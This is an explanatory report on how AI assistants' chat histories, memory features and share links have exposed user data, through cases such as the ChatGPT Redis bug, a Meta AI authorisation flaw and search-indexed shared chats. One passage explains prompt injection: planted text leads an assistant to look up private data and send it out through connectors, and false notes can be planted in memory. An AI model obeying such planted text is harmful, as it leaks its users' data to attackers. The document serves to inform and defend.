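# How AI assistants' chat histories, memory and share links expose user data

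## What AI assistants store about their users and who can reach it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Three of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The company that runs an assistant (its provider) keeps a chat history under each user's account, which contains past conversations, their titles and any files the user uploaded. Most assistants also have a memory, which is information they carry from one conversation into later ones. Most can also create a share link, a web address that shows a copy of a conversation to anyone who opens it. Chat histories, memories and share links have all exposed private data, in different ways.

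In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, says memory has to serve hundreds of millions of users over several years. A fault that affected one in 100,000 weekly users would reach about 12,000 people.

### One conversation, from typing to deletion

When someone asks an assistant about a worrying blood test and attaches the laboratory's report, the provider's servers receive the question, the file and much other data. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026), the data Google collects includes the user's approximate location, device and browser identifiers, content from connected apps, crash and debugging data, and the summaries and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates. The software also gives the conversation a short title in the sidebar,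 and a title such as "Abnormal blood test" reveals the subject even to someone who sees nothing else.

ChatGPT keeps a conversation in the chat history until the user deletes it, and archiving it doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may also save an uploaded file, such as a laboratory report, to a separate area called the Library (Space, on some accounts), and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. Any text the model drew from the file stays readable in the conversation for as long as the conversation exists, even if the user deletes the file, OpenAI notes in its instructions for deleting uploads. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access, but OpenAI keeps the conversations that already used material from it.

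Some copies of chats go to places the user cannot see. Google passes a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who rate the answers and look for abuse. It detaches the chats from the account before outside contractors receive them, but a person who has typed their own name, town and diagnosis may still be easy to recognise. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them because they seem to break its rules. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down also creates a longer-lived copy of the related data.

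Providers sometimes promise businesses zero data retention, meaning they do not store prompts and answers after serving a request. Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests, so the company needs to keep them for 30 days. By default, no employee can read this data. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

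If memory is on, the assistant may also save the blood test there. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it described steps to steer ChatGPT away from saving health details unless the user asked. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, includes a warning that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory until the user switches them on, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026). Google tells Gemini users that the assistant may use sensitive information from their chats to personalise answers.

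If the user then sends the conversation to a sister by share link from a personal ChatGPT account, the link shows a snapshot that leaves out later messages unless the user updates the link. If the sister continues the conversation, ChatGPT creates a separate private copy in her account, which the user cannot delete. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* sets out both rules.

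When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen at once and its share link stops working. OpenAI and Anthropic both commit to erasing it from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Backups can take longer, and OpenAI allows up to 30 more days for those of Library files. Deleting the chat may not remove saved files, saved memories, copies made by people it was shared with, or copies handled by reviewers. If the user let Anthropic train on the chat, deleting it does not undo training that has already happened.

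The public knows about this life cycle mainly from the providers' help pages, which describe how the companies intend their systems to work. An outsider can see that a chat no longer appears on screen but has no comparable way to confirm that the provider has erased it from its servers.

### Two kinds of memory

Assistants carry information forward in two ways. With saved notes, the assistant writes down separate facts ("has a toddler", "prefers short answers") and the user can list, edit and delete them. With automatic use of past chats, the software draws on the chat history itself, by searching it or by condensing it in the background into a picture of the user. The mechanism at the moment of use is much the same for both: the software places the relevant notes or excerpts in the text that the model reads before it answers. (This is also why memory interests attackers, since a false note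 will come back in later conversations.)

ChatGPT's memory began as saved notes. OpenAI started a small test on 13 February 2024, launched the feature that April and extended it to free users in September. ChatGPT began using past chats automatically for subscribers on 10 April 2025, and free users got a lighter version in June. OpenAI calls the background process behind this "dreaming". It reads across many conversations and updates what ChatGPT stores about the user, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one once the date has gone by. OpenAI began rolling out a rebuilt version, meant to do most of what saved notes used to do, on 4 June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott.

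Google added these features in the same order, with less time between them. Paying Gemini users got saved notes on 19 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests*. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) announced on 13 February 2025 that Gemini could recall subscribers' earlier conversations. The larger change came on 13 August 2025, when Gemini began to learn from past chats without being asked, for both free and paying users, starting in selected countries. The setting was on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that the change would reach the EEA, the UK and Switzerland within weeks.

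Claude gained the ability to search past conversations at a user's request on 11 August 2025 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude can now remember past conversations*) and an automatic memory on 11 September (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, automatic memory reached the most expensive individual plan on 23 October 2025 and free users on 2 March 2026. At first, Claude wrote a daily summary of the user's chats. Since July 2026 it has saved individual entries during conversations, and these are on by default for personal accounts.

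The two kinds of memory have partly merged, as Claude now writes notes on its own initiative and ChatGPT shows its background picture of the user as an editable summary. Anthropic tells users that everything Claude remembers appears in the settings as a list of topics, while OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details the assistant can still use. The assistants also differ in what happens when a user deletes the chat behind a memory. Google advises users who want Gemini to stop using a past chat to delete it. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. Claude's older summary dropped information from deleted chats, but Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the new entries stay until the user removes them one by one. A user who let Claude save sensitive topics and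 later deletes only a chat about a blood test is therefore worse off under the new design, because the memory entry remains.

Since March 2026, Gemini has also let people upload a whole chat history exported from another assistant, according to Google's *Release Notes*. A second company then holds a copy of the history under its own rules.

### The ways in

There are six main ways someone can reach this material without the user intending it, and some expose much more of it than others.

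A bug may expose one user's stored data to another. A provider serves millions of people from shared machines, and its software has to match every stored item to the right account. When the matching fails, one person can see another's data without attacking the system, though they usually see a fragment they didn't choose.

Anyone who finds a share link can read the conversation behind it. Such a link is a capability URL, meaning that the address itself grants access. The recipient needs no account, but the conversation is safe only while the address stays among the people meant to have it. OpenAI's personal share links cannot be restricted to named people and have no expiry date. Links from company workspaces are stricter, since only eligible members of the same workspace can open them. In August 2025, Google's search engine was listing public ChatGPT links until OpenAI withdrew the feature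 responsible, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*. Links can also expose other people's data. When people use a small app that someone else built with Gemini's Canvas tool, the app's creator can see what they enter, and anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved with it.

Intruders can get the most data at once from the databases where chats are stored. Someone who breaks into one, or finds one left open to the internet without a password, can copy many users' conversations. Smaller apps built on the large companies' models keep their own copies, so there are far more databases to protect than there are well-known assistants.

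The fourth way, prompt injection, is peculiar to AI systems. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is to work on as one body of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. An attacker places text in a web page, file or message, and when the assistant reads it during an ordinary task, it follows the text as if its user had written it. The text might tell the assistant to look up something private and send it out (a step called exfiltration), for instance inside a web address that the attacker controls. How much an attacker can steal depends largely on connectors, which let an assistant read or act in another account such as a mailbox or a file store. A successful injection can reach the current conversation and perhaps the memory, and if a mailbox is connected, it may also reach years of email.

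People other than the owner can also get into an account. They can use the password or a session token, the secret that a browser holds after login so that the user does not have to type the password on every page. The website treats a thief who copies the token as already logged in, and often does not ask for a password or a code from a phone. Infostealers, a type of malware, copy saved passwords and session tokens from infected computers in bulk. A partner who has the user's unlocked phone needs neither a password nor a token. Employers have their own access to work accounts. On Claude's business plans, the owners of the organisation's account can export even "incognito" chats, which do not appear in the employee's own history.

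Courts and public authorities can also compel the provider to hand over user data. Google lists legal requests from governments among its grounds for processing Gemini data, and OpenAI had to explain to users how a court order, issued after the *New York Times* demanded data, affected its normal deletion of chats. Courts and authorities can obtain only data that the provider still has or that an order forbids it to delete.

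### How an assistant account differs from email and search

People have kept sensitive records with internet companies for decades, and an email account is in some respects still a more valuable target than an AI assistant's chat history. It holds messages from other people as well as the owner's, often going back many years, and it receives the password reset messages for other accounts. A search history holds thousands of short queries with their times, but a reader has to guess what the person was looking for.

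An assistant's chat history often describes the user's situation directly, because people get better answers when they explain it in full sentences and in the first person. They also attach documents such as contracts and laboratory reports, and the assistant adds its own inferences. An intruder in an assistant account can open the memory summary instead of having to search through messages, as they would in a mailbox. They can also ask the assistant for the summary, and Google suggests the prompt "What do you know about me?" for this purpose.

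Some assistants can now also act for their users. Since July 2026 Claude has been able to draft and send email and change calendars through its Microsoft 365 connector, in organisations whose administrators allow it. Since November some subscribers in the United States have been able to link their bank, credit card and investment accounts to Claude and ask about their balances. Gemini can carry out tasks in a remote browser that Google runs, and Google stores that browser's cookies, including the session tokens that keep the user logged in to other websites. Someone who takes over the user's account may therefore be able to set tasks for a browser that is already logged in to those websites.

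The risk depends on how a person uses the assistant. Someone who uses it for recipes and has connected nothing to it has less at stake in the assistant than in their inbox. Assistant data is also becoming harder to separate from a person's other data, since Gemini can now use a subscriber's Gmail, photos and search history if the subscriber turns that on (it is off by default).

### Where the evidence comes from

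Each route to user data leaves a different kind of evidence. Companies' post-mortems of their bugs explain causes and dates well but include only what the company chose to disclose. Searches of the public web find only the shared chats that a search engine or archive happened to pick up. Researchers also plant fake secrets and watch for their use, which can prove that someone was reading but seldom who. Attacks demonstrated on live products show that something was possible on a given date, and controlled experiments add success rates under conditions the experimenters chose. Usage studies give some idea of what people type, and prices on criminal markets give some idea of what a stolen account is worth. Court filings and regulators' decisions are the most reliable source on what a provider kept or handed over, but they cover only disputes that reached a court or regulator.

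## Bugs that showed users other people's chats

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found conversations in their sidebar that they had never had. One of them asked on Reddit whether others saw the same thing, and people on Twitter posted screenshots of histories in languages they never used. Before OpenAI had commented, *Data Breach At ChatGPT* (Outlook Business) reported that it was not yet clear whether a breach had happened or ChatGPT was making up the conversations.

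The titles belonged to real people. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day. Later that week, it published a post-mortem tracing the fault to a bug in an open-source library, freely available software that its servers relied on. The leak did not involve an attacker.

### What strangers could see

Users could see chat titles from the history of another person who was using ChatGPT at the time. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active around the same time.

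OpenAI investigated further and found that payment details had leaked too. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time, ChatGPT Plus (the paid version) subscribers who opened their subscription management page may have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card. Some subscription confirmation emails, which contained the card type and last four digits, also went to the wrong people. Full card numbers did not leak.

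OpenAI estimated that the bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. Later summaries sometimes misreport this as 1.2% of all subscribers, a larger group. The figure counts everyone whose details could have appeared to someone else. A stranger could see them only by opening a misdirected email or clicking through to the subscription page during the window, so OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data anyone actually saw was extremely low. It didn't publish a headcount and gave no estimate for chat titles.

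### How a reply reached the wrong person

ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis, a widely used program for fast temporary storage, so that they didn't have to query the main database for every request. They connected to Redis through a library called redis-py, which kept a pool of open connections. Each request borrowed a connection from the pool and returned it afterward.

On each connection, requests wait in one queue and replies in another. The replies have no label linking them to a request, so the library assumes that the next reply in the queue answers the request it has just sent. This works as long as every reply is read. But OpenAI's server handled many users at once by switching between their requests, and it could cancel a request partway through. If it cancelled after sending the request but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the queue.

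Suppose that two people, A and B, open ChatGPT at about the same time.

1. The server takes a connection from the pool and sends Redis a request for A's chat titles.
2. A closes the page, and the server cancels the request. Redis has already received it and sends the titles anyway.
3. The library puts the connection back in the pool with A's titles still waiting in the reply queue.
4. The server takes the same connection to fetch B's titles. It sends the new request, then reads the first reply in the queue, which contains A's titles.
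5. B sees A's titles in the sidebar. B's own titles now wait on the connection for whoever uses it next.

A programmer had reported this bug to the library's maintainers three days before the outage. *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023) included a short script that reproduced it. The script stored the word "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar, then requested foo and cancelled the request a thousandth of a second later, while the reply was still on its way. After that, each request received the reply to the one before it. The request for bar returned "foo". The script then sent a ping, a test message to which Redis answers "PONG", but the library read the leftover "bar" and reported that the ping had failed. A last request for foo returned "PONG".

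The failed ping also helps to explain why most of the mix-ups in ChatGPT exposed nothing. The mismatched data usually caused a server error, and the user had to try again. The data got through only when it happened to be the type that the server expected. A request for one user's chat titles could return another user's titles, but a billing record returned for the same request would normally have caused an error.

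The bug occurred only when a request was cancelled at a particular moment. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests, and from then on each connection had a small chance of returning bad data. OpenAI did not say what the change was. It said some confirmation emails might have gone to the wrong people before that date, but it had not confirmed any cases.

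### Repairs, and the check that was missing

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and by the end of the week described the bug as fixed, but other users of the library could still be affected. drago-balto's follow-up report, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, showed that the maintainers' first fix covered only commands sent in batches, and that a single command could still leave its reply behind. OpenCVE's entry for this flaw, *CVE-2023-28859*, lists versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as the ones that fixed it. OpenAI had also written that the bug appeared only in the part of the library made for Redis Cluster, which spreads data over several machines, but drago-balto's scripts triggered it without Redis Cluster. Other companies could therefore have had the same leak without knowing it, and at least one other developer wrote under the first report that the bug was affecting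 their service.

The catalogue's earlier entry for the bug, TuxCare's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), gives it a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the bug is hard to exploit and exposes only limited data. These are reasonable for a library in general, but they don't account for what a particular company sends through it. Engineers who prioritize repairs by score could easily have put this one off.

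The library was arguably only half of the problem. redis-py moves data between programs and has no information about who owns it. ChatGPT's own code could identify the logged-in user, but it still displayed whatever data came back. If every record in the cache had carried its owner's account number, the code could have discarded any record that didn't match the account making the request. In the example, B would have seen an error or a short delay instead of A's titles.

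OpenAI in effect accepted this, since its list of repairs includes "redundant checks" that data from the cache matches the requesting user. These protect users even if the library has another bug of the same kind. OpenAI also tested the patch extensively, searched its logs to check that only the right people could see messages, and combined several sources of data to identify whom to notify. It improved its logging to detect any recurrence and strengthened the Redis system to reduce connection errors under extreme load.

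However, an owner check depends on the server correctly identifying who is logged in. If the server looks up the user through the same faulty cache, it may get A's identity when B makes a request. It would then fetch A's records for B, and the check would pass. The identity has to come from a source that the same fault can't corrupt, and the check has to cover every way data leaves the system, including emails and web pages.

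### Meta AI: a number that opened other people's prompts

In the Redis incident, the server requested the right record and received the wrong one. Meta AI, the assistant made by Facebook's parent company, had a different flaw. It identified the logged-in user, but one feature did not check whether a requested item belonged to that user, so it could return a stranger's record. Security engineers call the first step authentication and the missing check authorisation.

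*How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) describes the flaw step by step. Sandeep, who founded the security company AppSecure, found it while looking for bugs that Meta pays outsiders to report. He asked Meta AI for an image, clicked the edit button and typed a hyphen as his editing instruction. Before the request reached Meta, he paused it with a tool that lets testers read and alter the traffic between a browser and a server. The request contained a long number that identified the image set to be edited. When he replaced it with the number of another user's image set, the server sent back that user's prompt and what the AI had generated from it.

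Sandeep wrote that an attacker could find such numbers in shared web addresses or guess them, because their format was predictable. That made the flaw more dangerous per item than the ChatGPT bug, because an attacker could target a person whose link they had seen, or write a program to try one number after another. A ChatGPT user could not choose whose titles appeared or easily repeat the accident. Sandeep did not publish how often a guess would hit a real item, so it is unclear how fast guessing would have worked. Longer, random numbers would have made guessing impractical, but they would not have protected a person whose number was already visible in a shared address.

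Sandeep's write-up lists private AI conversations among the things at risk, but the steps he published returned only prompts and results from the image feature, not a user's whole chat history. Image prompts can still be very private, and he mentions personal scenarios and sexual content as examples.

He reported the flaw on 26 December 2024. Meta put a temporary fix in place on 24 January 2025 and a full fix on 24 April. It paid him $10,000, and AppSecure said in a press release that Meta paid another $4,550 for related issues. In its reply, as Sandeep reproduced it, Meta acknowledged that someone could have accessed users' prompts and AI-generated media, and added that it had "found no evidence of abuse". Meta did not explain how it had checked. Abuse would have looked much like ordinary image editing, so the statement is reassuring only if Meta's logs recorded both who sent each request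 and who owned the item.

For ChatGPT, an ownership check would have been a backup for a library that normally worked, while for this feature of Meta AI it was the only defence. In both cases, the server should compare a record's owner with the requester each time it returns the record, whether the record's number came from the server's own code or from the user.

### Character.AI, December 2024

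Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, often about intimate matters. In December 2024, a large number of its users reported landing in strangers' accounts. Tangermann, in *Controversial Chatbot Company Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each*, collected their posts, which described whole chat histories and identifying information. Many of these users had ended up in the account of the same person, called Adrian. A Character.AI spokesperson told Tangermann that the company had become aware of an issue, quickly corrected it and was investigating.

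The company later gave more detail on its blog, which Kim (2024) summarised in *Character.AI Discloses Brief User Data Exposure Incident*. While updating the list of featured characters on its homepage, Character.AI had exposed some users' account information to others for about ten minutes. This could include names, profile texts, voices and chats. Usually only one section of an account was visible, and where chats appeared, it was mostly the first page of a chat with a single character. The company said the incident affected less than 0.01% of users, or fewer than one in 10,000.

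Users thought they had been logged in as someone else, while the company described a fault in what the site displayed. According to a single post cited in Tangermann's article, some people who tried to delete Adrian's account deleted their own instead. That fits the company's version, because it could happen if the site showed people Adrian's pages while they were still logged in to their own accounts. The evidence is thin, though, and Character.AI did not explain how a homepage update exposed private chats. It said it had changed its procedures for altering critical infrastructure and added technical controls.

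### Stray answers that may not be anyone's

The most serious recent suspected case involves the Claude API, through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's models. On 5 June 2026, some API customers reported answers unrelated to what they had sent. In one widely shared case, one person's task seemed to appear in a response to somebody else. According to cside's *AI API security* (2026), the incident affected Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic opened an investigation at about 15:19 UTC and marked the incident as resolved at 18:28.

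Anthropic logged the event as "elevated errors on many Claude models". VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* noted that the official incident report did not mention any exposure of customer data. TechRound reported that Anthropic was investigating the claim of a leak, so it remains unconfirmed.

cside, a company that sells security software for web browsers, compared the reports with the Redis incident and argued that such faults become more likely as AI companies grow, because each extra cache, router or connection pool is another place where replies can cross. The reasoning is plausible, but cside offered no count of incidents to support it. It also advised customers with regulated data to choose zero data retention. That limits what a later break-in could expose, but it would not stop a live answer from going to the wrong customer,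 because the mistake happens before any question of storage arises.

An answer that seems meant for someone else is weaker evidence of a leak than an unfamiliar chat title in the sidebar. Titles come from stored data, so an unfamiliar one points to another user's record. But if some other bug sends the language model an empty or garbled request, the model will still write a coherent reply, sometimes on a random subject or in another language, and that reply can look exactly like somebody else's.

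A user of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, had this experience and reported a suspected leak on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Data Leakage from some one else during (in another language)*. Someone apparently from Cursor's support staff replied that the request had run under the user's own account, with no sign of another person's chat or files, and that the model had produced corrupted text. The user was not convinced. The company can settle such a dispute by checking its logs, but the user would need the supposed other person to come forward.

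The damage from a real cache mix-up depends on how the company has divided its cache. Portkey runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to AI models and can store the answers for reuse. In July 2025 it introduced a bug that caused cache collisions, in which different requests could match the same stored answer. Portkey reported in *Cache Collision (Now Resolved)* (2025) that no collision had crossed between customers' accounts, or between the separate partitions that customers can set up inside their accounts. This protected customers who had kept their users' data in separate partitions, but if many people shared one undivided cache, an answer written for one of them might have gone to another.

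*ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's web version that could give an attacker a user's whole account. Flaws like this are closer to account theft than to bugs that mistakenly show users other people's chats.

### How much the companies' accounts can establish

Only OpenAI could have traced the strangers' chat titles in users' sidebars to a server change at 1 a.m., or worked out which subscribers to notify. Its explanation is also unusually easy to check, because the faulty library is public and drago-balto had described the same mechanism before the outage. Outsiders can't check the other companies' explanations this way. Character.AI named a trigger but no mechanism, and Meta's explanation reached the public through the person who found the flaw.

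The companies also decided what to count. OpenAI's percentage covers payment details but not chat titles, and Character.AI didn't state how many users its percentage covers. No outsider has the logs needed to check either figure.

These cases also don't show how often such bugs occur. ChatGPT and Character.AI users had posted about the faults before the companies explained them, and Sandeep published the Meta AI flaw himself. The public record is therefore skewed towards faults that ordinary people can see on their screens or that a researcher chooses to write about. A person whose chat has appeared on a stranger's screen usually sees nothing unusual and won't find out unless the stranger speaks up or the company sends a notice.

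## Shared conversations that appeared in search engines

Users create share links to show a chat to someone, whereas the bugs described above exposed chats that users had not shared. On five known occasions between 2023 and 2026, search engines listed shared chats where anyone could find and open them. The first, in 2023, involved Bard, the earlier name of Google's Gemini. Shared chats from ChatGPT and Grok (the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI) appeared in 2025, and Claude's appeared in both 2025 and 2026.

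### Why nobody finds these links by guessing

The address of a shared chat contains a random string of characters that the provider's server generates to identify the chat. An attacker could in principle try strings until one works. Sandeep thought the same kind of guessing was possible with Meta AI's image numbers, which were predictable.

Random strings have far too many possible values for an attacker to find share links by guessing. One common format, the version 4 UUID, has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. Six bits are fixed and the other 122 are random, which gives 2^122 or about 5.3 × 10^36 possible strings. If a billion share links are live, each guess has a probability of 10^9 ÷ (5.3 × 10^36), or about 1.9 × 10^-28, of hitting one. An attacker who tries a billion strings a second can then expect one hit every 5.3 × 10^18 seconds, which is about 170 billion years.

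The figure of 122 bits is an assumption. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes each Claude link as a long random string that nobody can guess but does not give its length, and other services may use shorter strings. With 80 random bits, the same attacker, making a billion guesses a second, would find a shared chat about every two weeks. However, no provider's servers would answer that many guesses from one attacker, and at a thousand a second it would take about 38,000 years.

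People who collect shared chats in bulk also use addresses that are already public instead of guessing them. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from five services by searching the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, for addresses that began like a share link.

### How a page gets into search results

A search engine goes through four steps before it lists a page.

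1. The engine learns that the address exists. According to Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*, this typically happens in one of two ways. The site's owner submits the address, often in a sitemap (a list of the site's pages), or the engine finds a link to it on a page that it already lists.
2. The engine's crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, checks the site's robots.txt file for addresses that the owner has asked it not to fetch.
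3. If the file allows it, the crawler downloads the page. The server's reply has two parts, a header that browsers don't display and the page itself, and the owner can put a noindex instruction in either.
4. If the crawler finds no noindex instruction, the engine can add the page's text to its index. People can then find the page by searching for words in it.

A share link can be exposed when the user posts it on a public forum, or when a friend who received it privately does. *sharetrawl* (2026), a dataset of shared chats, also found links in web archives, public code and the records of URL scanners, which check web addresses for malware. A scanner might publicise a link that nobody posted, for instance if a recipient's email filter submitted it.

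Site owners sometimes block a page in robots.txt and also mark it noindex, but the block stops noindex from working. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page, so it never reads the noindex instruction. If other pages link to the address, the search engine may still list it. Google has explained this for years, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, and Google's Martin Splitt advises against using both rules on the same page. For noindex to keep a page out of search results, the owner has to let crawlers open it.

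### Bard, ChatGPT and Grok

Bard's share screen offered to "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected". Willison (2023), a software developer, explained in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results* that Google's own crawler had picked up some of the shared pages because Google had not set noindex correctly on them. He considered this a mistake rather than a design decision, and did not say how many chats were affected. Google removed the chats from its results that year. Google publishes the guidance on noindex, so its error suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

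The ChatGPT conversations exposed in July 2025 were made searchable through a deliberate feature. Users chose a chat to share and then had to tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The magazine Fast Company found almost 4,500 such chats in Google's results, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. Fortune (2025) noted that some were highly personal, even though the screen warned that chats could appear in search results.

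By 31 July, OpenAI had decided to remove the option. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Some of the 4,500 chats were surely made public on purpose, but nobody has separated these from the accidental ones. People had to take two steps and pass a warning to use the option, but OpenAI concluded that this was not enough. OpenAI's website had not always been clear either, and at one point it described shared links as "not designed to show up in public search results", Windows Central reported.

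Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, put the number of exposed ChatGPT conversations at almost 100,000, much higher than Fast Company's total. Fast Company counted what its own search found, while bulk collectors later worked from long lists of addresses, so the two figures don't measure the growth of one leak.

*Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reports that Grok did not warn users that pressing the share button created a page search engines could list. Some of these pages also gave access to images, spreadsheets and text documents that users had uploaded. On 20 August 2025, Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. A search the next day returned nearly 300,000, according to the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed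 in Google results*.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, used Grok's share button to send his team a summary of his blog posts and didn't know that Google had listed the page until Martin told him. Users of X had been warning about the listings since January. When OpenAI withdrew its own feature, Grok's official account claimed that Grok had no such sharing feature, and Musk joined in the celebration. xAI did not answer Martin's questions.

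The Grok total also includes chats shared for publicity. Marketers who noticed that Google listed the pages discussed creating and sharing Grok chats that praised their businesses, to raise their search rankings. Other chats probably came from security testers probing Grok's limits. The number of people who exposed something by mistake is therefore smaller than the number of pages, by an unknown amount.

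### Claude in September 2025 and July 2026

*Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025) reported that, in September 2025, Google estimated it had indexed just under 600 shared Claude chats, even though Anthropic's robots.txt file already asked crawlers not to fetch them. Anthropic did not warn users that a shared chat could become public in this way. Unlike xAI, it kept uploaded files private, but readers could see the parts of those files that Claude quoted in some of its replies. The results disappeared from Google on 8 September, the day the article came out.

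The same thing happened again ten months later. On the weekend of 25 July 2026, Reddit users showed that a search limited to pages under a given address, using "site:" and the beginning of that address, brought up shared Claude chats. They found more than 200 conversations over at least 25 pages of results, according to a BBC report carried by Hiru News. Some of the chats were only weeks old. The share screen told users that "anyone with the link" could view a chat but did not mention search engines.

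Published artifacts also appeared in search results. People who published one saw a more explicit notice, which said the artifact would be "potentially visible in search engine results", according to a user quoted in *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* (Ancell, 2026). Anthropic's help pages were vaguer. *Publishing and Remixing Artifacts* (2025) said that publishing made an artifact publicly accessible on a separate website, but it did not mention search. The current page, *Share artifacts*, doesn't mention it either.

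The evidence conflicts on whether Claude's shared chats carried a noindex instruction. WIRED found from an old copy of Anthropic's robots.txt that the file was blocking crawlers from shared chats by September 2025 at the latest. It found no noindex tag on a sample of the exposed pages, even after the chats had disappeared from Google's results. But Search Engine Journal requested a live share page on 27 July and found a noindex instruction in the server's response header, whether the request appeared to come from an ordinary visitor or from Google's crawler.

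Both findings may be correct. A tag appears in a page's source code, while a header has to be checked separately. WIRED reported on the tag, so it may have missed a header on the pages it sampled. Anthropic may also have added the header after the chats came to light. Search Engine Journal could not tell when the header first appeared, but cited an independent consultant, Daniel J. Glover, who had described the same combination of header and block on 26 July.

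Either the pages had no noindex instruction, or they had one that Google's crawler could not read because robots.txt blocked it. In both cases Google could list a page's address as soon as it found a link to it, so the disagreement matters less to the original exposure than it seems.

This conflict of rules explains bare addresses in the results but not the text of chats. An engine that has never opened a page knows only its address and perhaps the words other sites used when linking to it. An address was enough for most of the harm. The Reddit users needed only a list of links, since robots.txt does not restrict people and each link opened a readable chat. If a results page displayed passages from a chat, or if someone found a chat by searching for a phrase inside it, the engine must have obtained the text another way. Its crawler may have fetched the page before the block existed, read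 a copy on another site, or ignored the block. Journalists mostly described chats they had opened and read themselves, which fits all of these explanations.

Artifact addresses begin differently from those of shared conversations, and Search Engine Journal found that Anthropic's robots.txt did not list them. Crawlers could therefore open artifacts and index their full text unless the pages carried a noindex instruction, which Search Engine Journal did not check.

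### Who made the chats public

Anthropic said shared chats appeared in search results because users had posted the links publicly. Its spokesperson told reporters in July 2026 that the company gave search engines no directories or sitemaps of shared chats, and that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". The company had given the same explanation in 2025. It also said that links sent in private messages would not appear in search results.

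Google spokesperson Ned Adriance similarly told WIRED that search engines do not control which pages are public, and that site owners have clear controls over crawling and indexing, which Google respects.

Martin spoke to a person whose name appeared in a listed Claude chat and who denied having posted it online, which is evidence against Anthropic's account. A single anonymous denial is weak evidence, and it may be compatible with what the company said about discovery, because the person could have sent the link to a colleague who posted it. But the phrase "unless people choose to share them themselves" leaves out this possibility, since the owner of a chat controls only who first receives the link. Anthropic now warns in its help pages that anyone who receives a public link can forward or post it.

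Outsiders could settle the matter if they knew where Google first saw each address. Pixel Envy complained that coverage of the case left this out, and argued that Anthropic should always have blocked the pages from indexing, whoever leaked the addresses. Developers quoted by Ancell similarly argued that a product that creates public links with one click should mark the pages noindex by default. Others in those discussions replied that users had chosen to make the links public and were responsible for the result. In *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, Schneier (2026), a computer security writer, summarised Anthropic's position as "not their problem".

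The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic explained how an address could leak, and its explanation is probably right in most cases, since no evidence has emerged that the company submitted the links itself. The critics asked why a leaked address should then appear in a search engine. Anthropic had control over that, and Martin had reported to it ten months earlier that robots.txt was not working. The wording of the share screen also supports the critics, because people commonly take "anyone with the link" to mean the people they send it to, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) observes.

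### A public feed and some stray prompts

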